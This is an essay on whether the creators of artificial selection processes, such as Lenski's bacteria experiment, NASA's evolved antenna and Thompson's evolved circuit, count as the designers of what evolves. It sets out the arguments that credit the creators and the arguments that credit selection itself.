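# Whether a system that evolved under selection was designed by the people who set up the selection

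## How a population acquires traits that nobody specified

A population evolves by selection when it changes over generations because some members leave more copies of themselves than others do. This happens in nature, but people can also set it up on purpose, with bacteria in a flask, computer programs, or lists of numbers that describe a circuit or a machine part. The *creators* of such a system are the people who build it, choose what it selects for and decide when to stop. They often end up with something intricate and useful that none of them specified or foresaw. Whether they designed it is a question for philosophers of biology, and also for patent offices and courts, because credit and liability can depend on the answer.

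### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running experiment of this kind with microbes began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the food runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, and the frozen cells stay alive. The researchers never mix the populations, and the strain does not exchange genes, so the populations change only through mutation, chance and differences in reproduction.

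Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* feed on glucose, which he deliberately kept scarce. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, explains that Lenski wanted simple dynamics so that he could relate gains in growth to individual mutations and see how similarly twelve identical populations would evolve. But the medium also contains citrate, at 1,700 micromoles per litre against 139 of glucose. *E. coli* cannot take citrate into the cell when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to help define the species, so every flask held a large second food supply that the bacteria could not use. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis added citrate to the recipe around 1950 because it helped penicillin kill bacteria in an unrelated procedure, not as a food for them to evolve to use. Citrate also keeps iron dissolved, and later laboratories kept the recipe.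 Blount attributes the large amount to "historical accident" and conservative lab practice.

Shortly before generation 31,500, cells that could grow weakly on citrate appeared in one of the twelve populations. After generation 33,000, stronger variants outnumbered the rest, and the population grew several-fold. On 25 January 2003 Tim Cooper, who was doing that day's transfer, noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Every earlier case of cloudiness had come from contamination, so the team discarded the population and restarted it in March from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. The researchers then found that the cells could grow on citrate alone. Sequencing later showed that the cells carried the mutations unique to that population, which ruled out contamination.

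The bacteria already had a gene for a citrate transporter, but it was inactive in the presence of oxygen. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing the gene next to a promoter (a switch that turns genes on) that works in oxygen. Further duplications strengthened the effect.

Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve, and appeared in only one flask, because the mutation was extremely rare and could have struck any population at any time. Or earlier mutations in that one population may have made it more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages and watching for the trait to return. If rarity alone were the explanation, old cells should have produced citrate users about as readily as recent ones, but they did not. Blount reports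 no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 ancestral cells, none among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations, and a significantly greater tendency to evolve the trait among later clones. Even among those later clones, the trait stayed rare. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that the replays started from 12 time points, covered some 40 trillion cells and yielded only a handful of mutants.

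After 30 years, only one of the twelve populations in the main experiment had evolved the trait, according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, agree on the count but dispute how much can be inferred from it about the role of history. Their own group had earlier selected directly for citrate use and obtained it through changes equivalent to those in Lenski's flask. Much the same trait, from the same kind of mutation, was thus a by-product in one laboratory and the goal in another, and an observer who had only the bacteria could not easily tell in which laboratory it had been the goal.

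Blount reports that Lenski's group had thought it possible that a citrate user would evolve, but made no extra effort to test for one beyond continuing the transfers. The group set the conditions, including the temperature and the daily dilution, but did not plan the trait.

### Variation, scoring and copying

What happened in the flask is a loop, and the easiest place to see its parts is a toy program that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1986 to teach the difference between selection and pure chance. The program has to arrive at a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which is 28 characters long counting the spaces. It works like this:

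1. It starts from a random string of 28 characters, drawn from the 26 capital letters and the space.
2. It copies the string many times, with a small chance of error at each character. These errors are the *variation*.
3. It compares every copy with the target line. The rule for comparing is the *fitness function*, a rule that scores each variant and so decides which of them the program copies next.
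4. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, however slight the resemblance, discards the others, and returns to step 2.

There are 27^28 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A program that had tried ten million random strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^25 of them. Dawkins's loop reached the target after 43 generations in the run he printed. His first version of the program took half an hour on his computer, and a rewrite in a faster language took 11 seconds.

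Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 28 characters already match, that the program redraws each character with a probability of 5%, and that it makes 100 copies per generation. A given copy has about a 37% chance of keeping all 20 correct characters and about a 1.5% chance of gaining a new one, so roughly 0.55% of copies do both. The chance that at least one of the 100 copies does both is a little over 40%, so the program gains a character every two or three generations at this stage. Drawing the remaining eight characters at random would get them all right at once only one time in 27^8, or about one in 280 billion. The program doesn't have to get them all right at once, because it keeps each partial success and builds on it.

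Dawkins's weasel program has its target phrase written into its code. Dawkins acknowledged that this makes the program misleading, since natural evolution has no distant target and selection always depends on short-term survival or, more generally, reproduction. The program therefore demonstrates that small gains can accumulate, but nothing about novelty.

Lenski's experiment runs the same loop, except that nobody scores the bacteria. Cells that divide faster on scarce glucose, or start growing sooner after a transfer, make up more of the 1% that goes into the next flask. The general term for whatever makes some variants leave more copies than others is *selection pressure*. Creators can apply it with a fitness function or by limiting the glucose in a flask.

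### What the creators fix in advance

Cases of evolution that people have set up can be roughly ordered by how much of the result was settled before the first generation. The weasel program is at one end, because its creators fixed the final result and left only the route to it to chance.

More often, the people who set up the selection specify what the result must do and leave its form open. Dawkins later described programs, written by others, that evolved drawings of spider webs and scored each web by how many flies it would catch. NASA engineers evolved a radio antenna from a specification of how it had to radiate, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the same principle to computer code, with language models proposing the changes. In these cases the creators can recognise a successful result but can't say beforehand what it will look like.

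Others reward intermediate steps. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, describes Avida, a software world in which self-copying programs receive extra processor time whenever they carry out a logical operation, so simple operations can be an advantage even before more complex ones arise from them. Avida's place in the order is debatable. Its creators specified several operations where an engineer might specify one, so they fixed more in advance. But programs don't have to perform any of these operations to copy themselves, and the creators did not specify how the operations should build on one another.

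Dawkins wrote another program that doesn't fit the order well. It draws branching figures he called biomorphs, and a person looks over each litter and picks one to breed. The code contains no selection criterion, and the person may have had no particular figure in mind until it appeared on the screen. The creators fix almost nothing about the product in advance, but they still make every selection.

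At the far end, the creators fix only the rules of copying. The classic example is Tierra, a program by the ecologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected that in most simulations of evolution, the simulator does the scoring and copying by criteria that a programmer wrote into it, and that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". He wanted programs that copied themselves. So he simulated a computer with a machine language of 32 instructions and enough memory to hold about 60,000 instructions, and put a single program, 80 instructions long, into it. This ancestor located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. Ray had first written it to debug the simulator, and he gave it no ability except to copy itself.

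The rest of Tierra manages processor time, memory and mutation, and no part of Tierra's code scores a program for what it does. Programs take turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts removing programs, broadly the oldest and most error-prone first. Bits flip at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and more rarely across the memory as a whole.

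Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions, and a single flipped bit was enough to produce one. Tierran programs find their own parts by searching for short patterns of ones and zeros. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program mistakes its middle for its end, computes its length as 45, and produces a daughter of 45 instructions that has no copying routine. The daughter cannot reproduce alone, but Ray's rules, which stopped programs from overwriting one another's memory, did not stop them from running one another's code. When the daughter finds no copying routine in its own code, its search extends into the surrounding memory, usually 200 to 400 instructions in either direction. If a full-length program lies within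 that distance, the daughter uses that program's routine to copy itself. Because the daughter is shorter than its host, it needs less processor time to copy itself.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions later got past the resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control, so the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a uniform population, in which programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between two such neighbours and intercepted control as it passed from one to the other.

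Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had "no idea" Tierra would produce all these types, and there is no reason to doubt him. But his choices influenced what evolved. He designed the language so that programs would often survive a mutation, unlike programs in ordinary machine code. Parasites of this sort could not have existed if he had not let programs run each other's code. A setting for how much processor time a program received for its size largely determined whether small or large programs prevailed. In a sense, he had also asked for unplanned results, because his definition of synthetic life required structures or processes "not designed-in or preconceived by the creator".

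The biologist Francisco Ayala, whom O'Neill quotes, dismissed all such programs by saying that "computers can give you only what you put in". This is exactly right about the weasel program, but it is true of Tierra only if "what you put in" includes everything that follows from the rules, whether or not anyone could have worked it out.

Ray passes on a warning from the theorist Peter Cariani that systems which evolve their own criteria of success make poor tools, since those criteria may diverge from their builders' criteria. Sometimes the two sets of criteria still agree. Ray later reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that programs had become 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours, partly through "unrolling the loop", a technique that human programmers also use.

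### Intention, control, and credit or blame

"Did Ray design the parasites?" combines three questions, because "design" can refer to what the creators intended, what they controlled, or what they deserve credit or blame for. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

Dawkins intended every letter of the sentence his program produced. Lenski intended to study how repeatable evolution is, and his experiment also produced bacteria that could use citrate, without his intending it. Ray's case is harder to classify because he intended something he had not thought of to appear, and it is not obvious whether that amounts to intending what did appear.

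People can control much of a process without intending its result. Lenski's laboratory set the temperature, the food and the size of every transfer. It ended the citrate-using population one January and brought it back in March. But it did not control which mutations occurred or in what order, and the replays suggest that the order mattered a good deal. With the biomorphs, the breeder makes the final choice in every generation, but may have no plan at all.

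Credit and blame don't closely follow either of these. Cooper noticed a cloudy flask and his colleagues worked out what was in it, so they deserve credit for a discovery whether or not anyone deserves credit for a design. Ray ran his programs only on a simulated computer, partly because he feared that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. If he had skipped this precaution and a program had spread, the fact that he never intended it would have been a poor defence.

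There are four main answers to the question of who designed an evolved product. The first is that the system's creators did, since they built it and chose what it would select for. The second is that selection did, because functional organisation is design even when no mind planned it (usually called "design without a designer"). The third is that nobody did, because design in the strict sense, or intentional design, requires someone to plan the product and act on that plan. The fourth is that design is shared and comes in degrees. On this view, Dawkins fully designed his sentence, Ray hardly designed his parasites at all, and most engineers who use evolution fall somewhere in between.

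## The view that whoever sets up the selection is the designer

Breeders have long talked about animals as things they make to order. Charles Darwin reports in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright said he could produce any given feather in three years, but would need six to obtain a head and beak. Nobody in Sebright's day knew how inheritance worked, and he could only choose among the birds that hatched, but he could still say in advance what he would get and roughly how long it would take.

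Some engineers who use evolution talk this way too. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) write of the radio antenna they evolved for NASA, "Our design was approved for flight". In a blog post for Scientific American, a synthetic biologist (someone who engineers living cells) describes design as something humans do on purpose, and lists "designing schemes and selections for directed evolution" as part of the field's work.

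But engineers also credit the software. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, from the same NASA project, describe their antennas as "automatically designed by evolutionary algorithms". In *Routine high-return human-competitive machine learning*, Koza calls genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs) an "automated invention machine". The way engineers talk doesn't settle much about who the designer is, so the case for the people who set up the selection has to rest on what those people do.

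### The decisions that creators make

John Koza pioneered genetic programming. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, he and Riccardo Poli list what a person has to specify before a run can start: the inputs and constants a program may use, the elementary operations it may perform, the fitness measure, the settings that control the run, and a rule for ending the run and picking out its result. In more general terms, anyone who sets up evolution in software has to decide:

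1. How to encode a candidate. The encoding limits what can ever appear in the population. If it contains only straight wires and turns, no run will produce a dish antenna.
2. How candidates vary, which includes how often errors occur and whether two parents can combine.
3. What to score, and how much each part of the score counts.
4. When to stop.
5. Which winner to use, since the highest score in a simulation may belong to something that nobody can build.

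Creators can leave some of these decisions to chance, as the NASA group did with an antenna for a communications satellite, TDRS-C. They started about 150 runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each and had the computer pick the population size, the number of antenna elements and the methods of variation at random. They then refined the best antenna from each run, refined the best 23 of those again, and built the one that exceeded the specification. The engineers still chose the type of antenna, how to score the candidates and how to narrow down the results.

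### NASA's evolved antenna

The group's better-known antenna flew on Space Technology 5, a mission of three 25-kilogram satellites that measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Linden and colleagues describe the work in enough detail to show where people made decisions and where they did not.

The mission's first planned orbit reached about 35,000 km above the Earth. The mission required an antenna that weighed less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. At every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, the antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic, which means that its signal had to be at least as strong as if it spread its power evenly in all directions. The requirements also limited how much power it could reflect back towards the transmitter, at one frequency for sending and another for receiving.

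The engineers decided to search only among wire antennas with four identical arms. They encoded an arm as a set of building instructions with two kinds of step: add a wire of a given length, or turn by a given angle about one of three axes. The program followed the instructions to build one arm, made three rotated copies, and simulated the complete antenna. The fitness function multiplied three numbers, and the program looked for the lowest product:

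F = reflection score × gain error × number of directions with too little gain (scaled)

The engineers shaped each part of the score. The reflection score, for example, put strong pressure on antennas that missed the requirement, less on those that had just met it, and none on those well inside it, so that selection would not keep favoring improvements that were no longer needed.

This produced an antenna that met the requirements, but while it was being tested for flight, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a signal of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the strength of an evenly spread signal, within 40 degrees of the antenna's axis. The old antenna could not provide this because its four symmetrical arms cancelled one another's signal along the axis, so the engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had proved difficult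 to make precisely. Because the satellites spun at about 40 revolutions a minute, the engineers replaced the third part of the score with a measure of how evenly the antenna radiated all the way round.

The engineers also rewrote the gain score so that each angle had its own target and weight. At most angles, an antenna received no penalty if its gain was 2 dBic or more. The penalty was one point for each decibel of shortfall between 2 and 0, and three points for each decibel below 0. The program then multiplied the penalty by the weight. At 70 degrees, on the higher frequency, the weight was 4, so a gain of 1 dBic produced a penalty of 4 points and a gain of −1 produced 20. At 20 degrees the weight was 0.4, and a gain of −1 produced only 2. The engineers chose the weights and the 2 dBic target to steer the search, and neither came from the mission's requirements.

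The engineers took less than a month to modify the software and evolve the new antenna. Three copies flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006 and were the first computer-evolved hardware in space. A contractor had also designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods. In tests on a mock-up of the spacecraft, which carried two antennas, two of the contractor's achieved 38% efficiency, one of each type achieved 80%, and two evolved ones achieved 93%. In the engineers' own accounts, Lohn and colleagues call the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, while Hornby, Lohn and Linden write that they outperformed it.

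### The argument from dependence

When the orbit changed, the engineers changed their choices, ran evolution again, and got a different antenna that did what the new mission needed. This suggests that people are designing a product if it changes whenever they change their choices, and changes in the way they want. On this view, the engineers designed the antenna and used evolution as a tool, much as a machinist uses a lathe.

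The engineers changed the number of arms, the rule on branching and the score all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. But they had a reason for every change, based on their knowledge of how antennas work. This gives them a stronger claim to be the designers than someone who altered the settings blindly until something worked.

For the original orbit, the group ran two evolutionary programs, one that allowed branching arms and one that did not. Lohn and colleagues report that the best antennas from both performed very similarly, so performance evidently depended more on what the engineers scored than on which of these encodings they used.

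The directed evolution of enzymes extends the argument to cases where the creators understand much less about how the product works. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the method, wanted the protein-cutting enzyme subtilisin to work in an organic solvent that almost disables it. She made random mutations in the enzyme's gene, put the mutated genes into bacteria, and screened the resulting enzymes for their ability to break down milk protein with the solvent present. Then she mutated the best one and screened again. After three rounds she had a variant with ten mutations that was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. There are more than 10^30 ways to change ten of subtilisin's 275 amino acids, and nobody knew how to calculate which of them would help, so Arnold could not have written the sequence down beforehand. Yet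 she got the property she was looking for, in line with her field's maxim that "you get what you screen for", and a different screen would have given her a different enzyme.

A product's dependence on someone's choices is not enough to make that person its designer, though. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria could not have evolved if Bernard Davis had left citrate out of the recipe, but nobody would say that Davis designed them. The argument excludes him only if it includes the condition that the creators could use their choices to push the product in a direction they wanted. Sebright, Arnold and the NASA engineers could do this, but Davis could not because he had no idea that including citrate would let bacteria evolve to eat it.

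But this requirement still counts too many people as designers. NASA's mission managers changed the orbit, knowing that this would change what the antenna had to do, and got an antenna that suited the new orbit. If being able to steer the result is enough, the managers designed the antenna too.

### Stating a problem and solving it

Robert Plotkin, a patent lawyer, would accept part of that conclusion. In *The Genie in the Machine* (2009), he compares a computer running invention software to a genie: a person supplies a "wish", an abstract description of the problem, and the computer turns it into a design. His example in *Why Wishes Should Be Patentable* is an antenna that must transmit certain signals within a range of frequencies and weigh less than two ounces. Plotkin divides engineering into four stages: defining the problem, working out the requirements, deciding what the parts must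 do, and deciding their physical structure. Computers have been taking over these stages, starting with the last. Programmers already stop at the third, because a computer turns their source code into something that runs. On Plotkin's account, the human contribution moves to the earlier stages, and he told IPWatchdog (2009) that inventors would have to become "more like Henry Ford and less like an automotive engineer". He thinks a sufficiently new and useful wish should be patentable.

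The obvious objection is that stating a problem well is not solving it. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in a sentence, but no one proved it for more than 350 years. The antenna project offers an even closer comparison, because the contractor worked for the same mission. People would say that the contractor designed its antenna, not the managers who stated what they needed. If stating the requirements doesn't make someone a designer when a person does the rest, it is hard to see why it should when a computer does. Plotkin concedes that in many fields the requirements are well known and engineers spend their time working out how to meet them.

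A defender of the creators can reply that the NASA engineers did much more than pass on the requirements. In hard cases, stating the problem in a form a computer can use is most of the solution. A requirement such as "at least 0 dBic" only separates success from failure, and if every early candidate fails, selection cannot favour any of them. The engineers had to turn it into a score that ranked slightly less bad antennas above worse ones, and choose an encoding in which small changes could lead to better antennas. (Some critics make the further claim that such choices build the answer into the search.) The evolved antenna still took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the contractor's, so evolution saved only some of the human labour.

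People can also easily underestimate how much an ordinary wish leaves out. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone wishing for their mother to be outside a burning building. The wish has to rule out exploding the building, or waiting until a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, because the person relies on many preferences that the wish doesn't mention. Software has the same problem. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, asks how anyone could write a fitness function for an operating system without having people try out every version.

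Yampolskiy reviewed the field's most celebrated results and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and as evolved from scratch if the run did not begin with an existing version. One system he discusses took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". He attributed such failures to the vast number of possible programs and the lack of a gradual path from bad ones to good ones. He also quotes the observation that people who evolve machines typically break the problem down first, evolving a fan blade instead of an engine or an airfoil instead of an aircraft.

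Yampolskiy's finding is now out of date in one respect, because language models can write programs that would take a person well over an hour, directly from a description and without any evolution. AlphaEvolve uses such models to propose changes, so its candidates tend to be plausible code instead of random edits. But AlphaEvolve would not meet his conditions either, because people give it a starting program, however rudimentary, and write the code that scores the results, and the language models learned from programs that people had written.

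These developments weaken the reply. The engineers' claim to have designed the antenna was plausible because they spent months of skilled work stating the problem in a usable form. Someone who types a one-line request to a language model also says what they want, but does very little of that work. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott draws a similar distinction in patent law. He thinks a person who identifies a problem may sometimes count as an inventor, but someone who merely builds a general problem-solving system should not.

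So the reply is right about the NASA engineers, but mainly about what their antenna does. They decided how strongly it should radiate in each direction, and their choices made it do so. They did not choose the bends in the wire, which gave it an unusual, organic-looking shape that they thought expert designers would be unlikely to produce. The contractor's engineers chose a shape because they understood what it would do, whereas the NASA team learned their antenna's shape when the run ended.

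## The view that selection does the designing

If the NASA engineers did not choose the bends in their antenna, something else has to explain why the bends work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career on the same problem in living things, and his answer was selection. "The biological world is packed with design", he said in the *Intelligent Design* episode of the radio show Philosophy Talk, adding that Darwin had shown how design can exist without a designer. In his view an eye really is well designed for seeing, and does not just look that way, even though the process that designed it had no mind.

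### Competence without comprehension

*Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from MacKenzie, a Victorian critic who thought it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is true, and he pairs it with a discovery by the mathematician Alan Turing. Before Turing, people worked as "computers", and they knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly by following rules about symbols, without knowing anything about numbers. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension.

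Dennett's example from nature is the larva of the caddis fly, which builds a sieve to strain food out of running water. The sieve resembles a lobster trap, and there are good reasons for the features of both. People who make lobster traps have understood most of the reasons for the trap's features, and one inventor wrote them down in a patent application. But neither the larva nor anyone else had the reasons for the sieve's features in mind when it evolved. They were still the reasons why the sieve worked, and biologists could discover them later. Dennett calls them "free-floating rationales".

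The engineers understood why NASA's antenna should radiate as it does, but nobody had the reasons for its bends in mind. On Dennett's view, the program's history of trials designed the shape.

Dennett acknowledges what people contribute. He calls anything that makes evolution more efficient at reaching good designs a "crane", and counts sex, language and culture among them. Biologists made tobacco plants that glow in the dark by giving them firefly genes. Such plants would almost certainly never have appeared without human help, but Dennett still considers them products of evolution, like spider webs.

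### A circuit that its creator could not explain

The most striking case for Dennett's view is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment, which used a Xilinx XC6216, a chip that software can rewire. The chip has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours and pass signals along. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what the 100 cells did and how they connected.

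The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. His equipment loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

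F = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the readings for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of the readings for 10 kHz) |

The bigger the difference between a circuit's responses to the two tones, the higher its score. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so either tone could produce the 5 volts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson set them by experiment so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. With both constants at 1, such useless circuits scored slightly above zero and evolution got stuck on them. Earlier runs had failed because they scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

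The best string in each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring, mostly of the higher-ranked strings, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The best circuit of the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high one, and by generation 2,800 this had reversed. In between, the best circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and he ended the run at 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

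Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant and checking whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells to tell the tones apart. Some cells could not be held constant without harming performance, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. One of these passed its result to no other cell, yet holding its output constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

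The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a logic gate that is either on or off. But a cell is made of transistors, which also have intermediate states, and the circuit depended on their physical behavior. It worked across the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the run. When Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

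Later analysis roughly explained the unconnected cells. They lay on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and they slightly altered the delays. But nobody could establish how the circuit measured time. During the high half of each wave, the whole circuit was inactive as far as anyone could detect, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half, it responded according to how long the half had lasted. One guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip. A computer simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

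Thompson's ignorance followed from how he chose to work. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would have to calculate how every piece of metal and silicon affected the others. Since this is impractical, engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts interact. Thompson dropped these restrictions. He thinks the result takes up much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he concedes that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

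People often make things without understanding why they work. Blacksmiths made swords long before anyone could explain why quenching hardens steel, but they knew that it did and quenched the steel for that reason. Thompson didn't know that putting an unconnected cell beside a signal path would help, and had no reason to put one there. The only available explanation for why that cell has the right setting is that circuits with other settings scored worse. Thompson's other work still mattered, because he skillfully wrote the score so that small improvements counted.

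### What creators write and what evolves

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swim. Shane Celis describes Sims's role in *Design With and Without Intelligence*, an essay for general readers that Celis wrote as a student at the University of California, Davis. According to Celis, Sims wrote a physics simulation for a world of solid blocks and devised virtual genes that specify the shapes of the blocks, how they connect, and how the joints between them move. He then set the goal that the creature that travels farthest wins. He did not specify how many blocks a creature should have, how big they should be, or how it should swim.

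The computer began with hundreds of randomly assembled creatures. Some did not move, and others flailed without getting anywhere. Hundreds of generations later there were several kinds of swimmer, including one with a large block for a head and a chain of smaller blocks that it waved like a tail. Celis says that Sims declared what he wanted and evolution determined how to achieve it.

Celis adds that running the process again would probably produce different swimmers. This poses a problem for the argument that the engineers designed NASA's antenna because it changed when they changed their choices. If Sims could make the same choices and get a different body, his choices explain why he got something that swims but not why he got this particular body.

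The computer scientist Lee Spector argues from his own experience of evolving circuits for quantum computers, work that shared a 2004 prize with the NASA antenna for results that rival those of human designers. In *And now, digital evolution* (2005), he writes that he created the "primordial ooze" and the programs for variation and selection, but could never have produced the circuits himself: "I am not a designer equal to that task, but evolution is."

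Spector was writing in a newspaper against the intelligent design movement, which holds that life is too complex to have evolved, so he had a reason to emphasise what evolution did and play down what he did. People also regularly take credit for things they could not have done unaided. Galileo needed a telescope to see Jupiter's moons, but he still gets the credit for discovering them. However, the telescope only helped him see what was there, and he worked out for himself that the points of light were moons, whereas Spector's program supplied the solution.

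The philosopher Robert Pennock argued in 2000, with some caveats, that a Darwinian process can make genuine discoveries. He was addressing a suspicion similar to one that might arise here, that the solution was somehow already in what Spector wrote. Pennock compared a program by Herbert Simon, which simulated scientific discovery by following explicit procedures, with neural networks, which are general learning systems without such procedures. When Simon's program found a scientific law, a sceptic could credit the discovery to Simon's procedures. Pennock then described two cases in which researchers had used evolution to develop neural networks that discovered previously unknown complex patterns. The sceptic's objection is harder to make in these cases, because nobody had written down a method for finding the patterns.

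Discovering a pattern in data isn't quite the same as designing something, because the pattern exists before anyone finds it, whereas Sims's swimmer did not exist before it evolved. Dennett would see little difference, since he treats designing as a search through a space of possible designs that already includes every possible swimmer. People who think that designing something means having a plan for it will reject this view, but they can still agree with everything Pennock says about discovery.

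### Whether "design" is only a metaphor

A common objection is that selection designs things only figuratively. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, wrote to him in 1866 to complain that even the word "selection" made nature sound like a person (Wasserman 2025, *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*). Wallace said that nature does not so much select good variations as exterminate bad ones. Darwin admitted that the term was "in some respects a bad one" but thought that readers would get used to it.

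*Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on how to talk about purpose in nature, treats Dennett's talk of design as deliberate shorthand for a long causal history of mutation and selection. If it is only shorthand, "selection designed the circuit" just means that circuits with higher scores left more copies until this one appeared. Thompson could agree with that and still say that he designed the circuit.

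Wallace's point about extermination leads to a more serious problem. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that selection only destroys. Suppose an animal has two offspring, one with a useful new trait. The other dies, and the survivor passes the trait on to its own young. Mutation explains how the trait arose, and inheritance explains how the young got it. They would have it even if their parent's sibling had lived. So on Sober's account, selection does not explain why any individual has the traits it has, and a process that explains none of a thing's features can hardly have designed it.

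The philosopher Karen Neander accepts this for a single round of elimination, but not for cumulative selection, in which each round builds on the last. In Thompson's run, for example, each generation had only 50 places, so whenever a poor circuit lost its place, the offspring of a better one could take it. The next useful mutation could then occur in any of a larger number of good circuits. Without the eliminations, the mutations that produced the final circuit would have been far less likely to combine. Nanay says that Neander's side of the debate looks "rather shaky", but he has also argued that selection can explain traits when resources are limited, and the 50 places were a strict limit. Sober's argument therefore does not seem to rule selection out in artificial evolution.

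Dennett answers the charge of metaphor by arguing that human intentions are products of selection too. In a passage that Nanay quotes, he compares a shopping list in someone's head to one on paper, and argues that both get their meaning only from the larger purposes they serve. Those purposes originate in natural selection, which shaped the brains that have them. "Intelligent designers" like us, Dennett writes, are "among the effects, not the cause" of the purposes in nature. If real design required a mind whose purposes did not come from selection, no human would ever have designed anything. Dennett sees no reason to accept human designers as real, despite their mindless origins, while treating the rest of what selection produces as only apparently designed.

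Critics deny that the origin of our intentions settles whose intentions they are. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett fails to show that our thoughts derive their meaning from anything else. Nanay points out that a thing can be partly due to something without being derived from it in any interesting sense. His shirt is white partly because he did not spill coffee on it that morning, but its colour does not derive from his care with the coffee. Similarly, an architect's buildings would not exist without the architect's parents, but the parents did not design them. Dennett's answer shows that a mindless process can produce designers, but a further argument is needed to show that the process is itself a designer.

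### If people invent by trial and error too

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that every real gain in knowledge, including creative thought, depends on blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. He knew that engineers don't try everything, but he thought their shortcuts, such as rules of thumb and reasoning, embody knowledge produced by earlier blind trials. If he is right, working by blind trial and error doesn't by itself disqualify selection as a designer, since human designers work that way too.

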